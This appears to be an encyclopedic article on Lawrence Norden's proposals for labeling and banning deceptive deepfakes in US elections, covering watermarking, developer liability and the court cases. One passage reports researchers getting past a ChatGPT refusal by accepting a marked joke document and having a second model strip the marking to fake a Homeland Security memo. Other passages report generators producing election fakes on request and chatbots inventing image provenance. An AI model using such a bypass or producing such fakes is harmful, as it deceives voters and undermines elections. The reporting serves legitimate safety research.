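# Lawrence Norden's proposals for regulating deceptive AI deepfakes in political campaigns

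## Who Norden is and what he wants regulated

Lawrence Norden is vice president of the Elections and Government Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. Since 2023 he has argued, usually with co-authors, that American law should require labels on deceptive AI-made campaign material and ban a few especially harmful kinds. Much of that material consists of deepfakes, which are videos, images or audio clips of a person made or substantially altered with AI. American campaigns doctored photographs long before generative AI, but the technology made convincing fakes quick and cheap to produce, and by 2023 presidential campaigns had started using them.

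Norden worked on voting machines before he turned to deepfakes. He is the lead author of *The Machinery of Democracy* (2006), a book on protecting electronic elections. In 2009 he chaired a bipartisan election summit for Ohio's secretary of state, and from 2019 to 2023 he sat on the board of advisors of the US Election Assistance Commission, according to the Brennan Center's biography *Lawrence Norden*. Much of his earlier work concerned whether election results could be checked. Norden recalled in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that 10 or 15 years ago many voting systems kept no paper record of votes. Nearly all now do, with Louisiana the main exception.

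Norden set out his position on deepfakes in several texts, some of them co-written. Two solo pieces appeared within days of each other in November 2023. One was a survey of state legislation, *States Take the Lead on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the other was a written statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings convened by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer (Norden (2023), *AI Insight Forum*). The fullest account of what he would regulate came a month later in *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena* (Weiner and Norden, 2023), written with Daniel Weiner, a Brennan Center colleague. Hasen (2023) remarked in a blog post of the same title that the paper echoed many recommendations in his book *Cheap Speech*.

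An August 2024 Brennan Center report found that many recent state deepfake laws might face legal challenges or might not apply to many forms of manipulated media, according to NBC News (*States are rapidly adopting laws regulating political deepfakes*). Norden and four co-authors then proposed a wider programme in *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025). His 2026 work includes a seven-author study of chatbots and election falsehoods, the Hendrix interview about it, and *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026), an essay with David Evan Harris on how easily users can get around AI models' election safeguards. Norden has therefore put forward most of the detailed rules jointly with others.

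### Deepfakes, synthetic media and manipulated media

Weiner and Norden distinguish three nested classes of media. The narrowest is deepfakes, which contain the likeness or voice of a real or fictitious person and are produced or substantially modified with deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind most current AI. Synthetic media is broader and includes anything that automated tools have created or modified, whether or not a person appears in it. One example is a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that went viral online.

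Manipulated media is the widest class. It also includes material altered with Photoshop, dubbing software or other ordinary editing tools. One example is the 2020 video, made without AI, in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seemed to be drunk and slurring her words.

Legislators had been choosing different classes of material to regulate, and some had chosen only part of one class, such as synthetic video of candidates. Weiner and Norden start with the widest class and narrow it by what the material would lead a reasonable viewer or listener to believe.

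### Why regulate

They ask four questions about any proposed rule: why regulate, what conduct to cover, how to regulate it, and whom to bind. The reason comes first because American law does not allow the government to prohibit deception just because it is deceptive. The government needs an independent justification, and the rule has to fit it, so a weak justification limits what the rule can cover, how it can regulate, and whom it can bind.

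An informed electorate is one of the two aims Weiner and Norden rank highest. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the leading campaign finance case, the Supreme Court called citizens' ability to make informed choices among candidates essential. That interest has long supported rules that make advertisers disclose who they are and who funds them. Weiner and Norden think it would almost certainly justify labels on deepfakes in campaign ads too, because the labels would tell viewers that a scene never happened. They also see a strong case for banning some deepfakes, such as a deepfake of a candidate put out by an opponent.

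The other aim is a sound electoral process, which Weiner and Norden want to protect from two kinds of falsehood. The first is a lie about where, when or how to vote, which can keep a person from voting as effectively as turning them away at the door. The second is a fabricated scene of fraud or other illegality, designed to make people reject a result. Weiner and Norden connect false claims of fraud to election violence, including the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. They find little or no value in either kind of material and are most willing to support bans on it.

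Weiner and Norden consider protecting candidates and election workers from malicious fakes a valid aim, but a weaker reason for regulation. Most candidates are public figures who have given up some protection of their reputations by running, and a blanket ban on fake depictions of them could chill legitimate criticism. Victims may also already have legal remedies. Two Georgia poll workers, for example, won a defamation case against Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump's lawyer, over his attacks on them after the 2020 election. Weiner and Norden would often rather make sure that general laws on defamation and emotional distress keep up with the technology.

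Courts are even warier of restrictions meant to improve political discourse in general. Deepfakes are false by definition, which should make regulators less likely to mistake a sincere opinion for a lie. But some deepfakes have real value as art or commentary, and courts may not accept better public debate as a sufficient reason for sweeping restrictions.

This ranking is based on legal footing and the risk to legitimate speech, and it is a poor guide to how much harm each kind of falsehood does. Weiner and Norden call deception about divisive social and political issues the most common type of disinformation. Many of the Russian ads directed at American voters in 2016 never mentioned a candidate. A law limited to the two favoured aims would not cover most such material, and Weiner and Norden advise that even a broader law should probably only require disclosure.

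### What the rules would cover

The scope works as a series of filters:

1. The material has to depict an event, a statement or conduct that did not occur, or a person who does not exist. Changing how someone looks, or putting a synthetic background behind them, is not enough.
2. It has to be convincing to a reasonable viewer or listener. The 2025 agenda merges this with the previous filter: the audience must come away with a "significantly different understanding" of what was said or done.
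3. It can be an image, an audio clip or a video. Text is outside the deepfake rules, though Norden and his co-authors want separate labels on some chatbot output from campaigns.
4. The tool makes no difference. Ordinary editing counts if the result passes the other filters.
5. The speaker and the channel decide how far the law should go, starting with paid campaign advertising.

The first two filters limit the number of labels. Panditharatne and colleagues reason that labels would mean nothing if nearly every ad carried one. They concede that the narrower rule may let some harmful content through.

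Audio is on the list because of what happened in Slovakia. Days before the country's 2023 election, fake recordings went viral in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-Western Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote and doubling the price of beer. The clips circulated on Facebook, where Meta's rules on manipulated media applied only to video. Šimečka's party lost a close race. Some commentators speculated that the fakes had made a difference, but the case is much stronger evidence of the gap in Meta's rules than of any effect on the result.

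Norden's solo and joint texts differ on which tools the rules should cover. In his Senate statement he asked for labels on *AI-generated* images, video and audio that depict candidates and events in substantially misleading ways. A month later he and Weiner wanted labels on all kinds of manipulated media in professional campaign ads, and the 2025 agenda likewise applies the same rule to AI and basic software. His Senate request may have been narrower only because the senators had asked about AI.

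The wider rule does avoid a problem raised by critics of deepfake laws. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, point out that AI is hard to define in a statute. A bad actor can get around a narrow definition by producing the same lie with another tool, while a broad definition may cover ordinary photo editing and even autocomplete. The wider rule applies regardless of the tool, so switching tools doesn't evade it. It deliberately covers photo editing, so it relies heavily on the requirement of a convincing false event to exclude harmless retouching.

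The last filter ranks political communications by their priority for regulation. Paid ads come first, whether they are from candidates, political action committees (PACs, which raise and spend money to influence elections) or other groups with an electoral message. Unpaid communications from candidates and PACs come next. Weiner and Norden think "a case can be made" for covering some deepfakes that campaigns send through any channel, including encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. Ordinary people posting their own political views come last, because laws that cover them are the most likely to be challenged in court. The exception is material that aims to disenfranchise voters or fakes illegal acts to discredit an election, which the rule would cover no matter who shared it.

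### The electioneering model and its gap

Ads from candidates and PACs are easy to classify because their purpose is to influence elections. Ads from other groups are harder to classify because an advocacy organisation can attack a candidate two weeks before the vote without telling anyone how to vote.

Weiner and Norden propose federal campaign finance law's existing definition of an "electioneering communication" as a model for covering such ads. The definition applies to paid broadcast, cable or satellite ads that refer to or depict a candidate, target that candidate's electorate, and run within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. An outsider can check these criteria from the ad and the calendar, without having to prove what the sponsor hoped to achieve. That is a considerable advantage for a deepfake rule, because the remaining dispute is about whether the depicted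 event took place.

The definition covers ads on broadcast, cable and satellite, but not on the internet. If a group ran an ad with a fabricated clip of a candidate on a local television station 20 days before a general election, the definition would cover it, but not if the group paid to run the same clip before online videos. Weiner and Norden therefore say that the framework would have to extend to online ads to be effective. Otherwise, a sponsor could avoid the rule by moving its money to the internet, where the fakes already circulate.

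### The Trump and Fauci images

In 2023 Florida governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign released AI-generated images of Donald Trump, his rival for the Republican nomination, hugging Anthony Fauci. Many Republican primary voters resented Fauci for the Covid-19 policies he had advocated.

The images meet every criterion for regulation. They show an embrace that never happened, and they were realistic enough to persuade a reasonable viewer that it had. Still images count as much as video. The campaign used AI, but the images would be treated the same if a skilled retoucher had made them. They came from a candidate's own campaign, and the government's interest in regulation is usually strongest for that kind of speaker.

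The images' early release would not have exempted them from a label either. Norden cited them in his statement of November 8, 2023, more than two months before the first nominating contest, so they fell outside the 30-day electioneering window. But Weiner and Norden apply that window only to outside groups, and they count a candidate's paid ads as campaign ads whatever the date. If the campaign had posted the images without buying ad space, the case for a label would have rested on Weiner and Norden's more tentative argument about unpaid campaign deepfakes.

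The rule would not cover even a nasty AI edit that makes Trump look older, angrier or more sinister in a real photograph, because the edit does not show a made-up event. Weiner and Norden recall that opponents sometimes darkened Barack Obama's skin in attack ads, and the rule would not cover that kind of edit either. They admit that such alterations range from innocuous to nefarious, but leave them out because limits on them would be harder to defend in court.

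Two of their other examples from 2020 are harder to classify. Joe Biden's campaign spliced video of Trump so that he seemed to call the coronavirus a hoax. That looks like a statement that never occurred, so the rule probably covers it. A Trump ad altered three photographs to show Biden "alone" and "hiding" during the pandemic. Under the 2023 wording, this could be either a false event or an unflattering edit with a changed background. The 2025 test of a significantly different understanding would more likely cover it.

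### How, and whom

Weiner and Norden would require labels on deepfakes by default, because labeling doesn't stop anyone from speaking and is easier to defend in court than a ban. They would ban only narrow categories, with exceptions for parody and the press.

The duties fall mainly on candidates, PACs and other paid advertisers who create or spread the material. The 2025 agenda adds people whom campaigns pay to influence voters with such content, so that campaigns can't avoid the rule by hiring others. Online platforms have a supporting role, chiefly keeping public records of political ads and taking reasonable steps to ensure those ads carry the required labels.

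### An amplifier of older threats

Norden and Weiner call deepfakes "less a freestanding threat than a threat amplifier," because deceptive ads, voter suppression and attacks on election workers all came before AI and would continue without it. Citing the security expert Bruce Schneier, Norden said in his solo Senate statement that AI will increase the "speed, scale, scope and sophistication" of threats to democracy. He urged Congress to deal with the underlying problems too, including foreign interference and undisclosed political money. If the harm lies in the deception, that is one more reason for the rules to cover ordinary editing as well as AI.

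His examples have changed since then. In 2023 they were mostly fakes of candidates. The Senate statement begins with a Chicago mayoral race, the Slovak election and the Fauci images, and that December Fortune (2023) reported his view that high-tech fakes had already affected elections around the world. The 2024 campaign was milder than many had feared. Panditharatne and colleagues later judged that it would be "a stretch" to say AI had transformed American elections, and that the worst-case scenarios had not happened.

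By August 2026 Norden was talking mainly about fabricated evidence of election fraud. He told Hendrix that he expected conspiracy theories about the 2026 results to repeat the tropes of every election since 2018, such as a worker stuffing a ballot box or new ballots turning up after the polls close. AI can now generate fake images and documents to support such claims. In one of his team's tests, ChatGPT refused to produce a federal document showing a cover-up of fraud in 2024, but offered a joke version from a "Department of Hypothetical Security", marked as fake. The researchers accepted the offer, then used another ChatGPT model to remove the marking and change the name to the Department of Homeland Security. Norden also linked false claims about elections to the treatment of election officials, around 30% of whom report threats, abuse or harassment in the Brennan Center's regular polls.

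Powers Gardner and Cleland saw the same shift. On the day of the midterms, they wrote that election officials now worry less about fake candidate ads than about fake evidence. They cited a report from Los Angeles County's registrar that people had used AI during California's June primary to manipulate public footage of ballot counting and stir up fraud claims. This is a single incident, but it resembles the fabricated scenes of fraud that Weiner and Norden cited in 2023 as part of their case for protecting the electoral process.

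The electioneering model is a poor fit for this kind of material. A fake video of ballot-stuffing need not show a candidate, an anonymous account can post it for free, and it may do the most damage on election night or afterwards, when rules that lapse on election day no longer apply. The only 2023 proposal that covers such material is the ban on faking illegal acts to discredit an election, which would apply to anyone. In 2026, Norden also asked AI companies for a common standard, or at least shared tools, so that one company's chatbot can recognise an image made by another company's system.

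## Labels on AI-generated campaign material

The 2025 agenda by Panditharatne and colleagues sets out the labeling rule in the most detail. A sponsor would have to label any image, video or audio clip that is artificial or substantially altered and that would give a reasonable viewer or listener a significantly different understanding of what people said or did.

The amount of AI in an ad doesn't determine whether it needs a label. A campaign could fill 30 seconds with AI-generated sunsets without needing one, but it probably would need one if it edited a genuine interview to change an opponent's "no" to a "yes".

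Weiner and Norden describe a bill in Congress, the REAL Political Advertisements Act, that would have required a disclaimer on any political ad with content that AI had generated "in whole or in part". An AI-generated sunset and a fabricated confession would then carry the same notice. Viewers who had seen it on dozens of harmless ads would have little reason to heed it on a dishonest one. Blanket labels would also attach a warning to legitimate uses of synthetic media. The law review article *(Synthetic) Stump Speech* points out that such media can lower campaign costs and illustrate more vividly what a political choice might lead to.

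Illustrations of that kind are hard cases for the threshold. In 2023 the Republican National Committee ran an ad made of AI-generated scenes, including a city on lockdown, a war between China and Taiwan, and migrants streaming across the border. Norden listed "false depictions of a dystopic future under President Biden" among the deceptive uses of AI in his Senate statement that year. But a viewer who knows there is no war over Taiwan would take that scene as a prediction, so the 2025 test would not require a label. The border scene is a stronger candidate for a label because a viewer could easily mistake it for news footage.

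The 2023 and 2025 wordings can also lead to different results. A Toronto mayoral candidate used AI-generated pictures in his campaign materials, which people discovered when they noticed that one supposed constituent had three arms. Weiner and Norden considered this relatively innocuous. Their 2023 wording covers convincing depictions of people who do not exist, so it would arguably have applied to a more convincing picture of the same kind. The 2025 wording probably would not, because the picture would not give voters false information about any event.

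### Wording and timing

Panditharatne and colleagues want labels to be brief and easy for a general audience to understand. Their example, "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated," fits both AI-generated media and video spliced by hand. One of the 2023 bills prescribed "Disclaimer: this output has been generated by artificial intelligence," which would be untrue of a hand-spliced video.

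The word "manipulated" is also harsher. A campaign that would readily admit to using AI may be reluctant to admit to manipulation, which could deter some fakes but also gives campaigns more reason to dispute borderline cases. Viewers would still have to work out which part of the ad was false.

A label can fail if it comes too late, as happened in Slovakia's 2023 election. While the fake recordings of Michal Šimečka were spreading, other AI-generated audio clips circulated with disclaimers. Weiner and Norden report that the disclaimers came 15 seconds into 20-second clips, so anyone who stopped listening before then heard the fake without a warning. At least one researcher has argued that the makers intended this delay.

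A law that prescribed only the words of a label would have allowed those clips. Panditharatne and colleagues also say that disclaimers should be clearly visible and legible, or clearly comprehensible in audio, but a notice that comes fifteen seconds into a clip can still be comprehensible. An audio rule would have to say when the notice must come, most obviously at the beginning.

Meta has since updated the video-only policy that did not cover the Šimečka recordings. Panditharatne and colleagues want every labeling law to include audio, which they consider among the most convincing kinds of fake content and the easiest to produce. Their American example is a robocall on the eve of the 2024 New Hampshire primary that used an imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting.

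### Public ad files and the platforms' duties

The duty to label is hard to enforce online, where advertisers can aim an ad at a small group and hardly anyone reviews it before it runs. The public ad files that Weiner and Norden want would help, because a reporter or a rival campaign could find an ad that only a few thousand people had seen. Their model is the Honest Ads Act, a bipartisan bill that would make major platforms keep public records of requests to buy political ads. They would also make the buyer state whether the ad used deepfake technology. Norden had asked for something similar in his Senate statement.

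The 2025 version of the file would cover more than the label does. It would record whether an ad was generated or substantially modified by synthetic means, even if the ad wasn't deceptive, so it would include an AI-generated sunset. The broader scope is sensible because researchers, unlike viewers, can sort through a long list. The weak point is that the information comes from sponsors, and a sponsor willing to run an unlabeled fake has little reason to declare it in the file.

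The 2025 agenda also proposes that major platforms use state-of-the-art tools to find and label some other deceptive political content themselves, and that people affected by a fake have a way to report it. The labeling duty could cover an anonymous account's fake video of ballot fraud, which a rule for paid advertisers would miss.

It would depend on tools that make serious mistakes. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five leading detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Overall, the detectors classified authentic images as AI-generated 13.33% of the time, and one did so 40% of the time. Platforms may have better systems, but even a much lower error rate would still result in false labels on many real photographs.

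Those errors could do more harm than missed fakes. In 2023 Norden warned the Senate about the "liar's dividend", the advantage politicians gain when they can dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. Politicians could cite a platform's mistaken label to support such a claim.

Platforms have nonetheless shifted some election oversight from professional fact-checkers and safety teams to automated systems and users, according to findings by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, reported in EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Meta's election plan relies partly on industry signals that identify AI-made files. These signals involve less guesswork than judging an image by its appearance, but they work only if the generator attaches them and they remain intact until the file reaches Meta.

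### Watermarks and the California AI Transparency Act

In his Senate statement, Norden asked Congress only to "explore" mandatory watermarking, in which a developer embeds a signal in AI-generated content so that software can identify it later. By 2025 he and his co-authors wanted lawmakers to require it. They cited the California AI Transparency Act, the first American law to mandate hidden marks in AI-generated images, audio and video. They also wanted future laws to require people who pass on the content to keep the mark intact.

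California's transparency standards became enforceable on August 2, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* had said they would. The law applies to AI providers with at least one million users. Ahmed (2026) explains in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that companies must mark their images and offer the public free detection tools. For Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, reporters checked thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that the tools needed work.

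Many people will ask a chatbot whether a picture is real instead of looking for a detection tool. As part of the 2026 study that Norden co-authored, the Brennan Center showed chatbots fake election images and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves. Norden told Hendrix that they were "terrible" at the task. Some made up stories about the fakes or credited them to real photographers.

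The researchers repeated the test after the California law took effect, and the chatbots still failed. Ahmed (2026) explains in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that this was mainly because most chatbots don't look for the digital labels that images must now carry. Norden said that Gemini was the only chatbot his team tested after August 2 that read the metadata, the information stored with an image file, and that its performance improved. It also became more cautious, reporting what the metadata showed and advising the user to check other sources.

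The law allows much of this failure because it does not require a company's mark to be readable by another company's tool. An image from Gemini can comply fully even if ChatGPT cannot read its mark. Norden requests a common standard to close this gap.

Chatbots are also poor at tracing real photographs. In 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten pictures by photojournalists, and none correctly identified where the pictures came from, RNZ (2025) reported. Better metadata would help only if cameras and news organisations attached it as well. In his 2023 statement, Norden asked for a similar measure, digital signatures on verified content.

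Norden and a software expert showed how easy it was to remove watermarks from AI images and get around Meta's labeling system, a Brennan Center colleague recalls in an article on Brewminate. The 2025 proposal to make later users preserve the mark responds to this problem, but it will mostly bind people who never intended to remove it. States also cannot easily control models whose developers have published their inner workings. Panditharatne and colleagues acknowledge that users can modify or remove these models' safety features.

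### Image generators and developer liability

In the spring of 2026, the Brennan Center also tested whether six AI image generators would make fake election material, and all six did. The results included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on a voter registration drive.

Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reran the tests in October and found real improvement at only one company, OpenAI. ChatGPT, which had occasionally produced realistic fakes in response to prompts about election fraud, now answered them with cartoons. Its faster version also drew the fake Homeland Security memo from the earlier test as a cartoon. Meta AI had become worse, producing a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April,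 though some of the text was garbled.

Gemini had become the best chatbot at reading hidden labels, but its own images had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark. EconoTimes notes that an invisible one remained. Only software can read that mark, so a voter scrolling past the picture would not see it.

The finding that every generator failed does not show how often each one fails. Other groups have published failure rates, though they used different prompts. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that popular image tools had created election disinformation in 41% of cases. In October 2026 NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reported a rate of 80% for OpenAI's new image generator on false claims about midterm candidates.

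NewsGuard's figure and the Brennan Center's praise for OpenAI seem to conflict because the two groups tested different things. ChatGPT produced its cartoons in response to prompts about election fraud, whereas NewsGuard asked for false images of candidates. A company can tighten its rules on ballots without protecting candidates. Norden's labeling rule most clearly covers fakes of candidates.

Most deepfake laws apply to the person who makes or spreads the fake, not to the company that developed the tool. Panditharatne and colleagues would legally require developers to take care to prevent reasonably foreseeable election harms. People who were harmed and attorneys general could sue for court orders and civil penalties. The harms they list include the spread of *unwatermarked* AI deepfakes that deceptively depict candidates or election officials in the period before an election.

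This would give developers a strong reason to watermark their output. Liability is less clear when someone else removes a developer's watermark. The proposed duty on later users suggests that the person who removed it should be liable, but that person may be impossible to identify.

Developers might also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post. Panditharatne and colleagues think this protection should not cover generative AI, because the model produces content itself rather than only displaying someone else's. Courts have not settled the question, and Panditharatne and colleagues would prefer that Congress settle it.

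The 2026 tests would matter in such a lawsuit because a developer will struggle to call the harm unforeseeable once researchers have publicly shown that its tool makes fake ballot-stuffing scenes on request.

### Campaign chatbots and bots posing as people

Candidates, parties and PACs would have to label any chatbot that holds continuing conversations with voters and any automated account that impersonates a human, whether or not the content is deceptive. The label would state plainly that the content came from an AI system or a software program, or that the account was a bot. If a bot shared mostly AI-generated content, its label would have to disclose both that the account was a bot and that the content was AI-generated. A bot run by a campaign would need a label even if it only "liked" a candidate's posts.

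Norden had already asked for labels on campaign chatbots in his 2023 statement. The 2025 agenda warns that such chatbots could tell voters falsehoods or make promises not in the candidate's platform. Bayar (2026) raised the same concerns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* two days after the midterms, as campaigns were using chatbots more.

From the proposed label, voters would know that they were talking to a machine, but not whether the candidate stood behind what it promised. The Brennan Center's tests of general-purpose chatbots suggest that mistakes could be common. All six chatbots in the 2026 study rejected false election claims, even under pressure, but half of their responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for instance, rightly dismissed the idea that bribing one worker could rig an election, but added that officials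 count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A campaign's chatbot might do better or worse, but the label would not correct its errors.

The rule would also miss operators outside American campaigns, such as the people behind an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026. They had used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented reporters, and people running an operation like that will not label it.

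### What labels can do for voters

Panditharatne and colleagues concede that disclosure is "not a panacea". Some people won't notice a disclaimer, others will see a copy with it removed, and microtargeted ads make enforcement difficult. Weiner and Norden made the same concessions in 2023.

Norden's demonstration supports the worry that watermarks can be removed. The 2026 tests show that a hidden mark is of little use to a voter whose chatbot doesn't check for it. But these tests of software did not measure how voters respond to a label.

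Finding out how labels affect viewers takes experiments on people, and whether viewers notice the label is only the first thing to measure. They might read it, believe it and still think less of the candidate in the fake. The sponsor would then have obeyed the law, but the target would still have suffered much of the damage. Viewers might also punish the sponsor for using manipulated media. This would make labels a useful deterrent against deceptive ads, but a rule that also required labels on harmless uses of AI would penalise campaigns for those too. Norden's legal case for labels rests on their leaving everyone free to speak, so it could hold even if experiments showed that labels work poorly. Such a result would do more to weaken the claim that labels produce a better-informed electorate.

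Norden and his co-authors would not rely on labels for deception such as a fake notice about polling hours, partly because a voter who misses the disclaimer may lose the chance to vote.

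## Bans on deceptive deepfakes and the First Amendment

Norden and his co-authors support bans most firmly where a lie could deprive someone of their vote. Panditharatne and colleagues want laws against knowingly spreading falsehoods about where, when or how to vote with the intent of stopping people from voting. These laws would cover a text message with the wrong election date and a fake recording of an election official. They would also cover AI developers who built or released a tool to suppress votes, even without proof that they knew a particular claim was false.

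A separate ban would cover digitally created or altered images, audio and video that show false obstacles to voting. The obstacle could be damaged voting equipment, a polling place that people can't reach or use, or an election worker turning voters away. A fake video of a fire at a polling station would qualify. The ban would apply only during the 60 days before an election, and only to people who knowingly spread the material with the intent to keep others from voting. Voters, voter assistance groups, and federal and state authorities could sue. Attorneys general would have to correct the false information if election officials had been unable to.

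The proposal on fabricated scenes of illegal voting or counting is more tentative. In 2023 Weiner and Norden saw a strong case for banning the use of such scenes to discredit an election. The 2025 agenda recommends only that policymakers consider a narrow ban.

### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, a fake Biden robocall urged New Hampshire voters to skip the presidential primary. Investigators traced it to a political consultant, a magician turned voice actor and two Texas companies, according to Truthout's *As Election Day Nears, AI Deepfakes Are Spreading and Facing Little Oversight*. One of the companies agreed to pay $1 million to settle with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls. State prosecutors brought 26 charges against the person responsible, as Larkin (2025) reported in *Regulating Election Deepfakes*. A jury acquitted him in 2025.

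Panditharatne and colleagues call the fake Biden robocall a prime example of why AI-assisted voter suppression needs regulation, but their proposed bans may not cover it. Urging people to stay at home is not clearly a lie about where, when or how to vote, and the list of false obstacles to voting includes only those involving equipment, polling places and election workers. To ban such calls, a legislature would probably have to add faked pleas not to vote from candidates or officials.

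### Candidate deepfakes and pre-election windows

In 2023, Weiner and Norden saw a strong case for banning some deepfakes of candidates made by their opponents. They thought broader bans could also be defensible if they applied only before an election and exempted parody. The 2025 agenda instead relies mainly on labels for deepfakes of candidates.

The legal outlook had worsened in the meantime. NBC News reported that Norden's August 2024 analysis judged most state deepfake laws vulnerable in court. That October, a federal judge blocked much of a California law, which the agenda calls "unduly broad". These developments may explain the narrower proposal.

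Weiner and Norden gave two examples of bans with a pre-election window, one from Texas and one from Minnesota. The Minnesota details below include a 2024 amendment described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

| | Texas | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Video of a real person doing something that never happened | Realistic video, audio or images of speech or conduct that never happened, made public without the person's consent |
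| Period | 30 days before an election | 90 days before an election; the amendment added the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting starts |
| State of mind | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | The same intent, plus knowledge or reason to know that the material is a deepfake |
| Penalty | Misdemeanor, with up to a year in jail | Criminal penalties; under the amendment, state and local candidates also forfeit their nomination or office |

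Suppose that, 45 days before a general election, someone posts a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. The post falls within Minnesota's window but outside Texas's. If the fake were an audio recording, the Texas law would not apply even on the day before the vote.

Limiting a ban to a window before an election reduces how much speech it affects and focuses it on the weeks when there is least time for a correction. But the cutoff is arbitrary, and a sponsor can publish a deepfake just before the window opens. A short window may also open after the first mail ballots have gone out.

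### Strict and exacting scrutiny

A deepfake ban restricts speech based on what it depicts. Courts presume that such a law is invalid and apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. The government must prove that the ban serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. If a less restrictive measure would work, the government must use it instead.

The First Amendment remains an obstacle to a ban even though deepfakes are false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having received military medals and rejected the idea that false speech as a whole falls outside the First Amendment. The recognised exceptions, such as fraud and defamation, usually involve a specific harm to someone.

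Weiner and Norden argue that many deepfakes deserve less protection because they are inherently deceptive. *Alvarez* only partly supports this argument. Two justices whose votes were needed for the result applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, but they also voted to strike down the law. The case supports the ban on lies about voting, where the harm is a lost vote, much more strongly than a ban on candidate deepfakes, where the claim of harm often rests on a guess about how voters will react.

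Disclosure rules usually face exacting scrutiny, meaning they must be substantially related to an important government interest but need not be the least restrictive option. The Supreme Court's concern for informed voters in *Buckley v. Valeo* is most relevant to Norden's proposals on disclosure.

Panditharatne and colleagues are also encouraged by *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on social media. They read the majority as willing to apply an even more relaxed test to a wide range of rules that make platforms disclose factual information about their services. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked parts of a California transparency law soon afterwards, but they think well-designed laws still have promising prospects.

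Their reading of *Moody* mostly helps defend duties on companies, such as reporting how many political deepfakes a platform has found, because a platform's description of its own service is close to commercial speech. A candidate's attack ad is political speech, so a rule requiring it to include a government-written sentence needs a different defence.

### News, parody and satire

In 2023 Weiner and Norden wanted clear exemptions for the press and for parody. Campaign finance law already exempts ordinary news coverage, and a broadcaster may need to show a deepfake to report on it. The 2025 agenda says only that there "could be a case" for exempting certain types of parody and satire, since they are less likely to deceive.

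Satire often works by looking or sounding like the real thing, so a test based on realism can easily cover it. This problem has been the main issue in the lawsuits over state deepfake laws.

### The California rulings

Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a fake campaign ad on July 26, 2024, with an AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris disparaging herself. He labeled it parody, but Elon Musk then shared it on X without saying it was parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called Musk's post misleading and signed legislation to outlaw such videos, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers.

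Kohls challenged two California laws. The Washington Times (2025) reported that AB 2839 applied to people who spread deceptive election content and covered the 120 days before an election. The state did not appeal the preliminary injunction of October 2, 2024, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. On August 29, 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled the whole law unconstitutional.

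In the ruling, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, citing the New Hampshire robocall. AB 2839 failed because of how it pursued that interest. It punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not fakes that could help one, and it treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than other speakers. It required only that harm be "reasonably likely", and almost anyone who received the content could sue. Mendez also found the standards too vague, and California's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

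Mendez suggested some narrower options, including a law limited to demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. That is close to the ban Norden and his co-authors support most firmly. Mendez did not rule that such a law would be constitutional, but his suggestion is the best support for their approach in any of these cases.

Their more tentative ban is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. AB 2839 also covered fakes of election officials and voting equipment that were likely to "undermine confidence" in a result, and Mendez found that phrase too vague. A ban could avoid the vagueness by listing the specific acts a fake may not depict, such as a worker stuffing a ballot box, and requiring proof of intent. But it would still prohibit a fake that discredits a count while allowing one that makes a chaotic count look orderly, and Mendez objected to that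 kind of one-sidedness in AB 2839.

Mendez also ruled against AB 2839's labeling requirement. The law allowed satire only if it carried a disclaimer, in lettering so large that it could fill the screen. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke". California compared its label to campaign finance disclosure and asked the court to apply exacting scrutiny. Mendez rejected the comparison and added that strict scrutiny would apply even if the comparison were valid.

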